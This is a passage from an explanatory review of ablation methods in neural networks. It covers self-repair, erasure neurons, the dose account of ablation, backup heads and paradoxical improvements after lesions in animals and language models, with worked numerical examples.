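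"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured each later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's original top answer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The paper calls this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

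In the intact model, the late MLP layers often lower the logit of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When the team ablated an attention layer that promoted the answer, these MLPs lowered its logit less.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a toy model in which x copies the input u and a later component f responds to x:

$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad x = u$$

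For erasure, f = −x. For self-repair in the narrow sense, f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe a partial form of erasure in which the later component cancels 70% of what the earlier one writes. With u = 1, setting x to 0 gives:

| Rule for f | y, intact | y, with x set to 0 | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
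| Erasure: f = −x | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Partial erasure: f = −0.7x | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, otherwise u | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Full erasure and self-repair both give a total effect of zero, so a researcher who measured only the total effect couldn't tell them apart. In full erasure, x never affected the output because f always cancelled it, whereas in self-repair, x did produce the output and f replaced x once it was removed.

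To measure compensation in the real model, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. When they ablated middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The amount removed and the amount restored were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where the relationship accounted for 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response there came from MLPs erasing less, while attention layers contributed more when the ablation was earlier. Much of the Hydra effect, broadly defined, therefore comes from later layers suppressing the output less, rather than from other components taking over the removed part's function.

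It is odd that training would make a model robust to damage it never suffers in use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favor models that still work without it, but they did not test this.

### How normalisation contributes

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, using a million tokens of text for most of them. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect:

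$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit. If nothing compensates, removing that contribution lowers the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair appeared even for attention heads in the last layer of the Pythia models. In the Pythia design, no attention head or MLP runs after these heads, so only the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its scale σ, could have compensated for their removal.

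Let r be the final residual vector and w the direction that determines the correct token's logit, so that logit = (r · w)/σ. Ablating a last-layer head changes r by Δh and the scale from σ to σ′. The change in direct effect, measured at the original scale, is ΔDE = (Δh · w)/σ. The new logit is then:

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta h)\cdot w}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta DE)$$

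Subtracting the original logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the scale ratio σ/σ′ is 1.02, the original logit is 15, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. Self-repair is therefore 0.29, or 58% of the lost direct effect, although no other component changed its output. A 2% rescaling has such a large effect because it applies to the whole logit, while the head supplied only a small part of it.

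Normalisation restores much less of the correct token's lead than of its logit, because it also raises the logits of strong rivals. Suppose a rival has a logit of 12 and the head contributed nothing to it. The rival rises to 12.24 while the correct token falls from 15 to 14.79, so the lead shrinks from 3 to 2.55. Without normalisation the lead would have shrunk by 0.5 instead of 0.45, so normalisation restores only a tenth of the loss. Probabilities depend on differences between logits, so measuring self-repair on a single logit can overstate how much of the model's prediction is preserved.

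Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream vector, and so shrinks the scale, because components tend to push the vector in similar directions. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of those tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had contributed positively to it.

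Normalisation offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers and models. This estimate is rough because Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% to stop extreme values from dominating the average.

### Erasure neurons and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the remaining self-repair to individual MLP neurons that they call erasure neurons. In the intact model, an erasure neuron lowers the correct token's logit in response to what an earlier head has written. With the head ablated, the neuron lowers the logit less. In the partial-erasure example above, the head adds 1 and the neuron subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the output falls by 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7.

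A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late attention head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the main compensating neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their changes partly cancelled.

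For the same head, self-repair also varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, later components restored almost nothing, while on others the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. Some heads had large direct effects that were not clearly related to how much the logit changed. Rushing and Nanda therefore called self-repair noisy and doubted that it has a single explanation.

They suggested one idea that could explain the backup heads. If each layer improves a running prediction of the next token, several heads may be able to make the same improvement, and once an early head has made it, later ones respond less. When the early head is removed, a later head makes the improvement instead. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names, which supports this idea. They also found heads whose direct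 effect shrank when they added the head's own output to its input. But some heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, didn't seem to have replacements, so this explanation probably covers only some tasks.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that later components already oppose the ablated component's signal in the intact model, and that ablation releases this opposition rather than recruiting anything. Erasure neurons fit this description well. The paper's new claim is that it also explains components that look like backups.

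In one experiment, four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had to say whether statements were true. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed in one detail, such as the name of a city. In each model, the answer depended heavily on one or two neurons, called the core. Replacing the core's activation with the one it had on the other statement in the pair cut the model's margin for the correct answer by 53 to 57%.

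Instead of simply deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength. Suppose a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint (a + a′)/2 and Δ the difference a′ − a. They set the activation to:

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value. At each dose, the researchers measured a later component's contribution by replacing its activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had dosed the core in the same way, and recording how much margin was lost. A negative contribution means that the component was working against the correct answer. They propose that the contribution of a component r follows a straight line, which they call an affine law:

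$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The intercept own_r is what the component contributes when the core supplies no information about the answer, and the slope γ_r is how strongly the component responds to the core. The paper calls a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an intercept of about −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73. On the fitted line, it lowers the margin by 1.06 in the intact model (λ = 1) but by only 0.33 when the core's signal is removed (λ = 0). A researcher who ablated the core would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and might call that compensation, but the same line describes its behavior before and after the ablation. At λ = −1, the neuron raises the margin by 0.40, favoring the original answer.

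An ordinary ablation also has a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. Setting the core's activation to v gives:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint m is 3. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, far beyond a full reversal. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +3, which exaggerates the neuron's normal signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation comes closer to removing the signal if the average is near 3, but when the two activations are close together, even a small difference between the average and m produces a large dose. In the study, doses from mean ablation reached 5.1 in absolute value.

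If the dose varies from prompt to prompt, the apparent amount of repair will vary too. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported, but Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat those experiments on ordinary text with a controlled dose.

### How well the dose account fits

Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, and tested the 81 that the core could influence. They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

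This count is weak evidence that the responses follow a straight line, because a component qualified if its slope was reliably different from zero, whatever the shape of its response. To test for straightness separately, the researchers fitted a line to each component's contribution at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contribution at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error, so the responses are smooth and roughly straight but measurably curved. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer predicts them well.

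A second test used GPT-2 Small and the indirect-object task. The core was the two name movers in layer 9, and the partner sentence had the names swapped. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all as counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. Five backup heads had slopes between about −0.02 and −0.13. Two other backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no clear response, although Wang and colleagues had listed both among the four backups that most resemble name movers. The result is convincing for head 10.7 but doesn't fully explain the backups.

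Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found opposition in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, they compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. So removing a layer from such a model should also remove some of the next layer's opposition to it. But this pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

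Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and from components they chose because their weights were easy to interpret. They also say that finding a component that has almost no response to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after ablation would count against their account. They found no clear case of this, but they don't rule it out elsewhere.

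### Removing components together

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used joint ablation to search for backups. They first ablate a chosen set of components S, then measure how much more each remaining component u matters:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

In the earlier example where either A or B could produce the output, removing B alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing B after A changes it by 1. B's score is therefore 1. An irrelevant component scores zero because removing it never changes the output. A component also scores zero if removing it has the same effect whether or not S is present.

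On their version of the indirect-object task, ablating the three name mover heads reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, which is good evidence of redundancy.

Gong and colleagues then tested how well their score could identify the eight backups among 141 heads. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUROC of 0.603, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ranking them by the new score gave 0.941. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, the new score's AUROC was only about 0.40, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers.

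This test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by ablating the name movers and looking for heads whose influence had grown. In a more independent test of whether these heads were responsible for the recovery, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, then held the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs so that they couldn't respond. This reduced the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the result for random heads varied widely. So these heads' responses account for much of the recovery.

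The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues used the method to complete circuits of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. The heads selected this way were more useful than random ones in all eight models, but more useful than the model's next-strongest induction heads, a harder comparison, in only five.

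Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant, which seems to contradict Ahmad and colleagues, but both accounts could describe the same heads. The eight backups were already somewhat active in the intact model, where together they directly added 0.57 to the logit difference. They added 1.68 after the ablation, and their contribution grew step by step as the researchers removed more name movers. A component can support the correct answer and still have a negative slope if it would support the answer more without the core. Recruiting a replacement would look different from releasing standing opposition only if the replacement did not respond to small reductions in the core's signal and then switched on at some threshold. The gradual response is evidence against a sharp threshold here, but does not rule one out in other models.

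*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) also uses joint ablation, on models that process images and text, in cases where an image conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads that promote the answer from prior knowledge changed many of the model's answers. In 85.5% of those cases, ablating any single head left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

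These percentages could arise without redundancy. Removing a single head reduced the margin for the prior answer by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, and an answer changes only when the margin falls below zero. If the margin is 3 logits and each of 21 heads contributes 0.2, removing any one head won't change the answer but removing all 21 will, even if their effects just add.

The same caution applies to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), which groups heads by how closely their weights let them communicate. One group contained all five known induction heads and two of the three name movers, and ablating it removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier in the text.

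### How self-repair distorts rankings

Researchers often rank components by how much ablating each one reduces the model's performance. Self-repair can misorder this ranking. Suppose head A directly adds 2.0 to the correct logit and later components restore 70% of that amount when A is ablated, while head B adds 0.8 and nothing compensates for its removal. Ablating A lowers the logit by 0.6 and ablating B lowers it by 0.8, so B ranks higher even though A contributes more than twice as much in the intact model. A backup head that contributes nothing until A is ablated ranks at the bottom.

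McGrath and colleagues found that direct effects and ablation effects were only weakly correlated in all but the late layers of their model, and that the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. They had expected the ablation effect to be larger, since removing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it.

Ranking components by direct effect misses those that work through others. In the indirect-object task, for example, the heads that detect the repeated name matter mainly because they change what the name-mover heads attend to. The ranking also ignores erasure, so a component can rank highly even if later neurons cancel most of what it writes.

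Rushing and Nanda argue that ablation can still identify the most important components. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still rank near the top when repair hides much of their effect. Ablation is more likely to misrank borderline components, especially if some have backups and others don't. The argument is reasonable for ordinary text, but on a narrow task repair can be almost complete, as it was when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers.

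The dose account also makes components harder to compare, because the same method, such as zero ablation, can remove one component's signal, reverse another's and exaggerate a third's. A ranking of components by ablation effect may therefore reflect these different doses as well as the components' importance.

Some researchers remove many parts at once instead of one at a time. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating single heads had little effect on most examples, so its method scores heads while ablating 75% of them together. When more than half of the heads were ablated during scoring, fewer heads from the resulting ranking were needed to account for the model's behaviour.

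A ranking can also leave a circuit incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses the case where either of two components can activate a third. A circuit that includes only one of the two can reproduce the behaviour perfectly, but a complete account must include both, because either can keep the model working if the other fails.

Wang and colleagues had proposed testing a circuit by removing the same components from it and from the full model, then comparing the results. Their 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would expose the largest gap, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore described the intact model well but poorly predicted the effects of removing some combinations of heads. Gong and colleagues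 repeated their search after removing the name movers and found eight heads. When they added these to a circuit without backups, the difference between the circuit's response to that removal and the full model's fell from 0.47 to 0.24 logits.

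## What does it mean when removing a component improves performance?

An improvement after removing a component, like a deficit, means that the removal has a nonzero total effect on that score. It doesn't establish that the component impairs the task, because the removal may have stopped a competing process, taken away a bias that usually helps, or lifted inhibition from another part. The removal may also have made the system more or less cautious, or the gain may come from how researchers scored the task or which ablation they chose.

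### Rats that compared sounds better

Athena Akrami, working in Carlos Brody's laboratory at Princeton, trained rats to hear two sounds a few seconds apart and report which was louder by poking their noses into one of two ports, which requires remembering the first sound. Neuroscientists had long thought that the posterior parietal cortex, the region that includes LIP in monkeys, supports this kind of working memory, so the team expected that silencing it with light would make the rats do worse. *Posterior parietal cortex represents sensory history and mediates its effects on behaviour* (Akrami, Kopec and colleagues, 2018) reports that the rats did significantly better. Brody recalls in the Simons Foundation's *How Prior Experience Influences Working Memory* that the result puzzled the team for a long time.

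They found an explanation by modelling the rats' choices. The rats behaved as if their memory of the first sound had shifted toward sounds from earlier trials. Suppose the first sound is 70 decibels, the second is 68, and recent sounds were quiet. A rat that remembers the first sound as 67 will wrongly choose the second as the louder. If the second sound is 72 instead, the same shift widens the gap from 2 to 5 decibels, but the rat would probably have been right anyway. The bias therefore causes more errors than it prevents.

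Silencing the parietal cortex weakened this pull from earlier sounds but left the rats' non-sensory biases and their memory of the current trial's sounds intact (Boboeva, Pezzotta and colleagues, 2024, *Unifying network model links recency and central tendency biases in working memory*).

Akrami then recorded from parietal neurons during the task and found that they carried far more information about sounds from previous trials than about sounds from the current trial. Earlier sounds had a larger effect on behaviour in rats whose neurons carried more information about them.

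The improvement alone would have been weak evidence for any particular mechanism, since the rats might have been more alert. The modelling traced the improvement to one source of error, but the team developed that explanation after seeing the surprising result, and researchers who look for what changed will often find something. The recordings tested the explanation with a different kind of data. If the parietal cortex supplies the pull, it has to contain information about earlier sounds, and the recordings could have shown that it didn't. The silencing was needed to show that the rats use this information. The correlation across rats is weaker evidence, because some other difference between the animals could affect both the neurons and the bias.

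Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues found in *History-based action selection bias in posterior parietal cortex* (2017) that silencing this area also makes mice rely less on their previous choices, but only if the silencing happens between trials.

Boboeva and colleagues built a circuit model of the rat result. A fast network stores the first sound, and a slower network, representing the parietal cortex, still holds sounds from earlier trials. Input from the slow network sometimes replaces the memory in the fast one. In a simplified version, the chance of an error is:

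$$p(\text{error}) = \varepsilon \times P(\hat{s} \text{ is on the wrong side of } s_2)$$

Here ε is the chance that an earlier sound ŝ replaces the memory of the first sound, and s₂ is the second sound. Suppose the first sound is louder than the second, and 70% of earlier sounds are quieter than the second. If ε is 0.5, the rat makes errors on 35% of these trials. If weaker parietal input reduces ε to 0.1, it makes errors on 7%.

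Weakening the connection between the two networks improved the full model's performance and almost eliminated the pull from the previous trial. The model was designed around the rat findings, so this only shows that the explanation can work. In a more independent test, 34 people compared sounds drawn from unusual distributions. A standard Bayesian model combines memory with knowledge of the typical sound. When most sounds were either quiet or loud, it predicted very good performance on some pairs for which the replacement model predicted poor performance. People's results matched the replacement model better. The apparent pull toward the average may therefore come from occasional replacements rather than from a stored average.

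Either way, using past sounds hurts performance here partly because the task makes them irrelevant. Outside the laboratory, consecutive sounds are often similar, so a recent sound helps an animal estimate one it remembers poorly. If loud sounds tended to follow loud sounds in the experiment, silencing the parietal cortex might reduce performance instead.

### An effect that reverses with training

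Removing the same component can help beginners and hurt experts. In Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Posterior parietal cortex mediates rarity-induced decision bias*, mice heard one of two tones and chose left or right. For each tone, one side gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%, so the best strategy was to always choose the 80% side. But when beginners (mice scoring below 65%) next heard the same tone, they were especially likely to repeat a choice that had brought a rare reward. An ideal learner would have been more likely to repeat choices that had brought common rewards.

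The researchers silenced the parietal cortex while the mice heard the tone and chose a side. This made beginners more accurate and experts, who scored above 80%, less accurate. In recordings of 3,135 neurons, about 20% changed their activity after a rare reward, and among neurons that favoured one side, the changes promoted the rewarded choice. As the mice learned, more neurons responded to the tone. In beginners, silencing therefore seems to have removed mostly unhelpful information about past trials, while in experts it also removed information about the tone.

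Chance could have produced a little of this reversal. Sheng and colleagues sorted sessions by accuracy on trials without silencing, then used the same measure as the baseline for calculating silencing's effect. A session with low baseline accuracy due to bad luck would be more likely to count as a beginner's session and would make silencing look helpful. But the recordings also support the reversal, and mice whose parietal cortex was silenced on rare trials learned faster, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

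Useful habits can cause a similar problem in people. Chi and Snyder (2011), in *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, gave people 27 matchstick puzzles with the same kind of solution, then one that needed a different kind. During the new puzzle, some people received a weak current intended to make the left anterior temporal lobe less excitable and the right one more so. Of these, 60% solved it, compared with 20% of those who received sham stimulation.

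With 20 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 12 to 68 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The current also targeted both sides of the brain, so the gain may not have come from reducing activity on the left. If the current worked by weakening the habit, it helped because the researchers chose a puzzle on which the habit fails. They did not test whether the current made people worse at more puzzles of the first kind.

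### A second lesion that restores vision

In 1966 James Sprague reported that a second brain lesion could undo the effects of an earlier one. After he removed a large area of visual cortex on one side of the brain, cats stopped responding to objects on the opposite side. They began to respond again after he removed the superior colliculus on the side opposite the first lesion, or cut the fibres connecting the two colliculi. One review, *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuospatial function*, describes the deficits as reversed, while another, *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*, calls the recovery partial.

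The usual explanation is that the second lesion removes inhibition, an effect called disinhibition. The colliculus on the damaged side loses excitatory input from the visual cortex, but the opposite side of the brain still inhibits it. *On the Application of Developmental Cognitive Neuroscience in Educational Environments* traces this inhibition mainly to the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, whose fibres cross between the colliculi.

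Suppose the colliculus on the damaged side gets 0.6 units of excitation from the visual cortex, 0.6 from other visual inputs, and 0.5 units of inhibition from the opposite side. The cat responds if excitation minus inhibition is at least 0.5.

| Input removed | Total | Does the cat respond? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | Yes |
| Visual cortex | 0.1 | No |
| Inhibition | 1.2 | Yes |
| Both | 0.6 | Yes |

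If a response counts as 1 and no response as 0, the interaction is 0 − (−1 + 0) = +1, so removing both does less damage than the single effects would predict. Inhibition from the opposite colliculus prevents the cat from seeing only after the cortex is gone, so the result does not show that it normally does so.

Vision can return without removing the inhibition. *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia* (Dakos, Walker and colleagues, 2019) describes three cats that had been blind on one side for at least two and a half months after similar cortical lesions. The researchers trained them with flashes and sounds that came from the same place at the same time. After seven weeks, all three responded to flashes throughout the formerly blind area. When lights appeared on both sides at once, two of the cats preferred the formerly blind side. The training left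 the inhibitory pathway in place, so these results fit the idea that vision depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition.

A second proposed mechanism is renewed plasticity, in which the new lesion makes the remaining tissue better able to learn from experience. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference*, tested this in a computer model of repeating spoken words. They first weakened the connections the model used to infer words from sounds. At trial 20, they added a second lesion by weakening the connections it used to predict its current state from the recent past.

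| Simulated damage | Average accuracy over 100 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| First lesion only | 62% |
| First lesion, then a mild second lesion | 84.5% |
| First lesion, then a severe second lesion | 34% |

By trial 20, the model with one lesion had almost stopped learning because its confidence was high even when its conclusions were wrong. The mild second lesion reduced that confidence and restarted useful learning. The severe second lesion shifted learning toward the newly damaged connections and worsened performance. The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but it wasn't meant to reproduce what happened in Sprague's cats.

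Timing can help separate the two mechanisms, which makes temporary silencing more informative than a second lesion. If the cause is disinhibition, performance should improve as soon as the inhibition stops and worsen when it returns. If the cause is renewed plasticity, improvement should require practice and may last after the second disturbance ends.

*A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing* reports one such test, in which disabling a frontal area on one side gave rodents a spatial bias. The bias disappeared when the researchers activated inhibitory neurons in that area on both sides. An imbalance between the hemispheres explains this well, although other areas may also have compensated. Human cases are rare, but Sajid and colleagues cite a patient who ignored the left side of space after damage to the right parietal cortex and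 recovered after a second lesion near the left frontal eye field.

### Copy suppression

Researchers have found several attention heads in language models that lower the score of the correct answer on narrow tasks. One is head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, a negative name-mover head in the indirect-object circuit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines what this head does on ordinary text. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict that "love" will come next because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. The paper calls this copy suppression.

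The team found evidence of copy suppression both on real text and in the head's weights. Of the sampled cases where the head helped most, 80% met their criteria for copy suppression. In the weights, about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary are among the ten tokens the head suppresses most when it attends to them. When the team deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. Ablating the head entirely increased the model's average loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the correct token.

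On the indirect-object task, however, the correct name always appears earlier in the sentence, so copying it is always right. Suppose that without the head, a model gives a copied token a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, and with the head it gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If copying is correct in 60% of cases, the average losses are:

| Test cases | Loss with the head | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
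| Copying is correct | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Copying is wrong | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| All cases | 0.67 | 0.98 |

Removing the head improves performance on a test containing only the first kind of case, but harms performance overall. A researcher who tested only the indirect-object task could easily conclude that the head harms performance, even though it is useful across ordinary text.

It is still unclear why training produces such heads. They might reduce overconfidence, suppress crude copying by earlier layers, or correct a side effect of using the same matrix to read and predict tokens. The last explanation can't be complete, because weaker copy suppression also appears in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

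Copy suppression also explains how the negative heads contribute to self-repair, since ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair McDougall and colleagues measured on the indirect-object task.

### More caution or less

In the copying example, the copied token gets the highest probability with or without the head. The model's accuracy is therefore 60% either way, and the lower loss comes entirely from better-calibrated confidence. In GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 similarly spreads the model's probability over more tokens and reduces its overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite.

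Animals can also score better by becoming more or less cautious. Suppose a mouse has to report a faint light, and the light appears on 80% of trials. Before the removal, it reports a light on 50% of trials with one and on 16% without. Afterwards, it reports lights more readily, and the rates rise to 84% and 50%. Accuracy rises from 57% to 77%, which looks like better vision. But the standard measure of sensitivity is:

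$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1 before the removal and 1 − 0 = 1 afterwards. The mouse sees no better than before and is only more willing to report a light. If the light appeared on 20% of trials instead, the same change would reduce accuracy from 77% to 57%.

### Removing weights and choosing the best result

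Removing part of a component's weights can also help. A weight matrix W is a sum of simple patterns:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each u and v is a direction, and σ measures the strength of the pattern linking them. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, removed the weaker patterns from chosen matrices after training. This method, called LASER, often improved performance significantly across several language models and datasets, without extra data or parameters.

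The improvement appears across a range of models and datasets, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain it. The removed patterns may be noise left over from training, or they may carry information that interferes with these tasks but helps with others. To tell which, researchers would need to check whether the same removal harms predictions on a broad range of text.

Testing enough ablations will also produce an improvement by luck. Suppose each of 100 ablations changes the correctness of ten answers on a 200-question test, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. A given ablation has about a 1% chance of helping on at least nine of the ten, which would raise accuracy by at least 4 percentage points. If the ablations' results are independent, the chance that at least one of them does this is 66%. Researchers therefore need to measure the gain on questions they did not use to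 choose the ablation.

Improvements can also depend heavily on the measure. Enkhbayar (*Atomic Literary Styling*, 2025) looked for neurons in GPT-2 Medium whose activity differed between Herman Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and imitations by GPT-4. Ablating 50 of the most discriminating neurons in one layer raised a style score from 0.793 to 0.997, so Enkhbayar suggests that neurons that respond to literary prose may interfere with writing it.

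This is weak evidence for that claim. The evaluation used three prompts and surface features such as word length and comma frequency, which are poor measures of prose quality. Removing one neuron lowered the score by 13.4%, removing two barely changed it, removing five lowered it by 8.0%, and removing ten raised it by 10.8%. In another test, ablating neurons in one to four layers always lowered the score. The paper is also inconsistent about the largest difference between the two texts, giving it as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another.

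The result is harder to interpret because the selection method ranked neurons by how much their responses to Melville and to the imitations differed, regardless of direction, so some of the 50 may have responded more to the imitations. Amplifying neurons that responded more to Melville also made the model's word lengths and punctuation more like his, the opposite of what we would expect if those neurons interfered with his style. A better test would ablate only neurons that respond more to Melville, compare the effect with that of ablating random neurons, and have readers judge the passages without knowing which came from the ablated model.

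### When a component really does impair a task

The explanations for an improvement predict different further observations.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| A competing process stopped | The errors that process causes become rarer, while other errors stay the same |
| A bias that helps elsewhere disappeared | The same removal hurts performance when the bias is useful |
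| Inhibition lifted | Another component becomes more active at once, and silencing it too eliminates the gain |
| Caution or confidence changed | Sensitivity or the ranking of answers stays the same, and the gain depends on the mix of trials or on how the score treats confidence |
| The measure is misleading | The gain disappears under a different measure of the same ability |
| Researchers chose a lucky ablation | The gain shrinks or disappears on new data |

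Several explanations can be true at once. The rat result fits both a competing process and a bias that could help in other situations, and head 10.7 affects both copying and confidence.

Removing a component from a neural network can also appear to improve performance because zero ablation reversed a signal, because of the final normalisation, or because the component was an erasure neuron. None of these shows that the component harms predictions on ordinary text.

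When removing a component improves performance, it is usually wrong to conclude that the component impairs the task, because this treats an effect that occurs under particular conditions as a property of the component. Gregory's radio example illustrates the same mistake with a resistor. For Akrami's rats, it is more accurate to say that the parietal cortex brings in information about earlier sounds, which lowers accuracy when those sounds are irrelevant.

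Some components may still be harmful overall. Training does not remove every useless or damaging weight, and a brain can keep a habit after conditions change. To establish that a component is harmful overall, researchers would need to show that removing it improves performance across the full range of conditions the system normally faces, on new data and with more than one removal method. Even then, the component might have been necessary for learning the task.

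## How should an ablation be run on a neural network?

Researchers running an ablation must choose which part of the network to remove, what value to put in its place, how to measure the effect and what to compare it with. Any of these choices can change the conclusion, as Huang (2026) shows in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* with a small experiment on GPT-2 Small. The model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should then produce the fourth. Huang ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads in turn to find which ones this copying depends on.

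### Choosing the unit

A researcher can remove a whole layer, an attention head, a neuron, a direction or a learned feature, such as one from a sparse autoencoder. Layers and heads are few enough to test one by one, but each may have many functions. A neuron, here one of the numbers inside an MLP, is much smaller, but it may still respond to several unrelated concepts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that this happens because networks represent more features than they have neurons. Networks do this by storing features as directions, which are combinations of many neurons' activity.

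To remove a direction v from an activation vector h, researchers subtract the projection of h onto v:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

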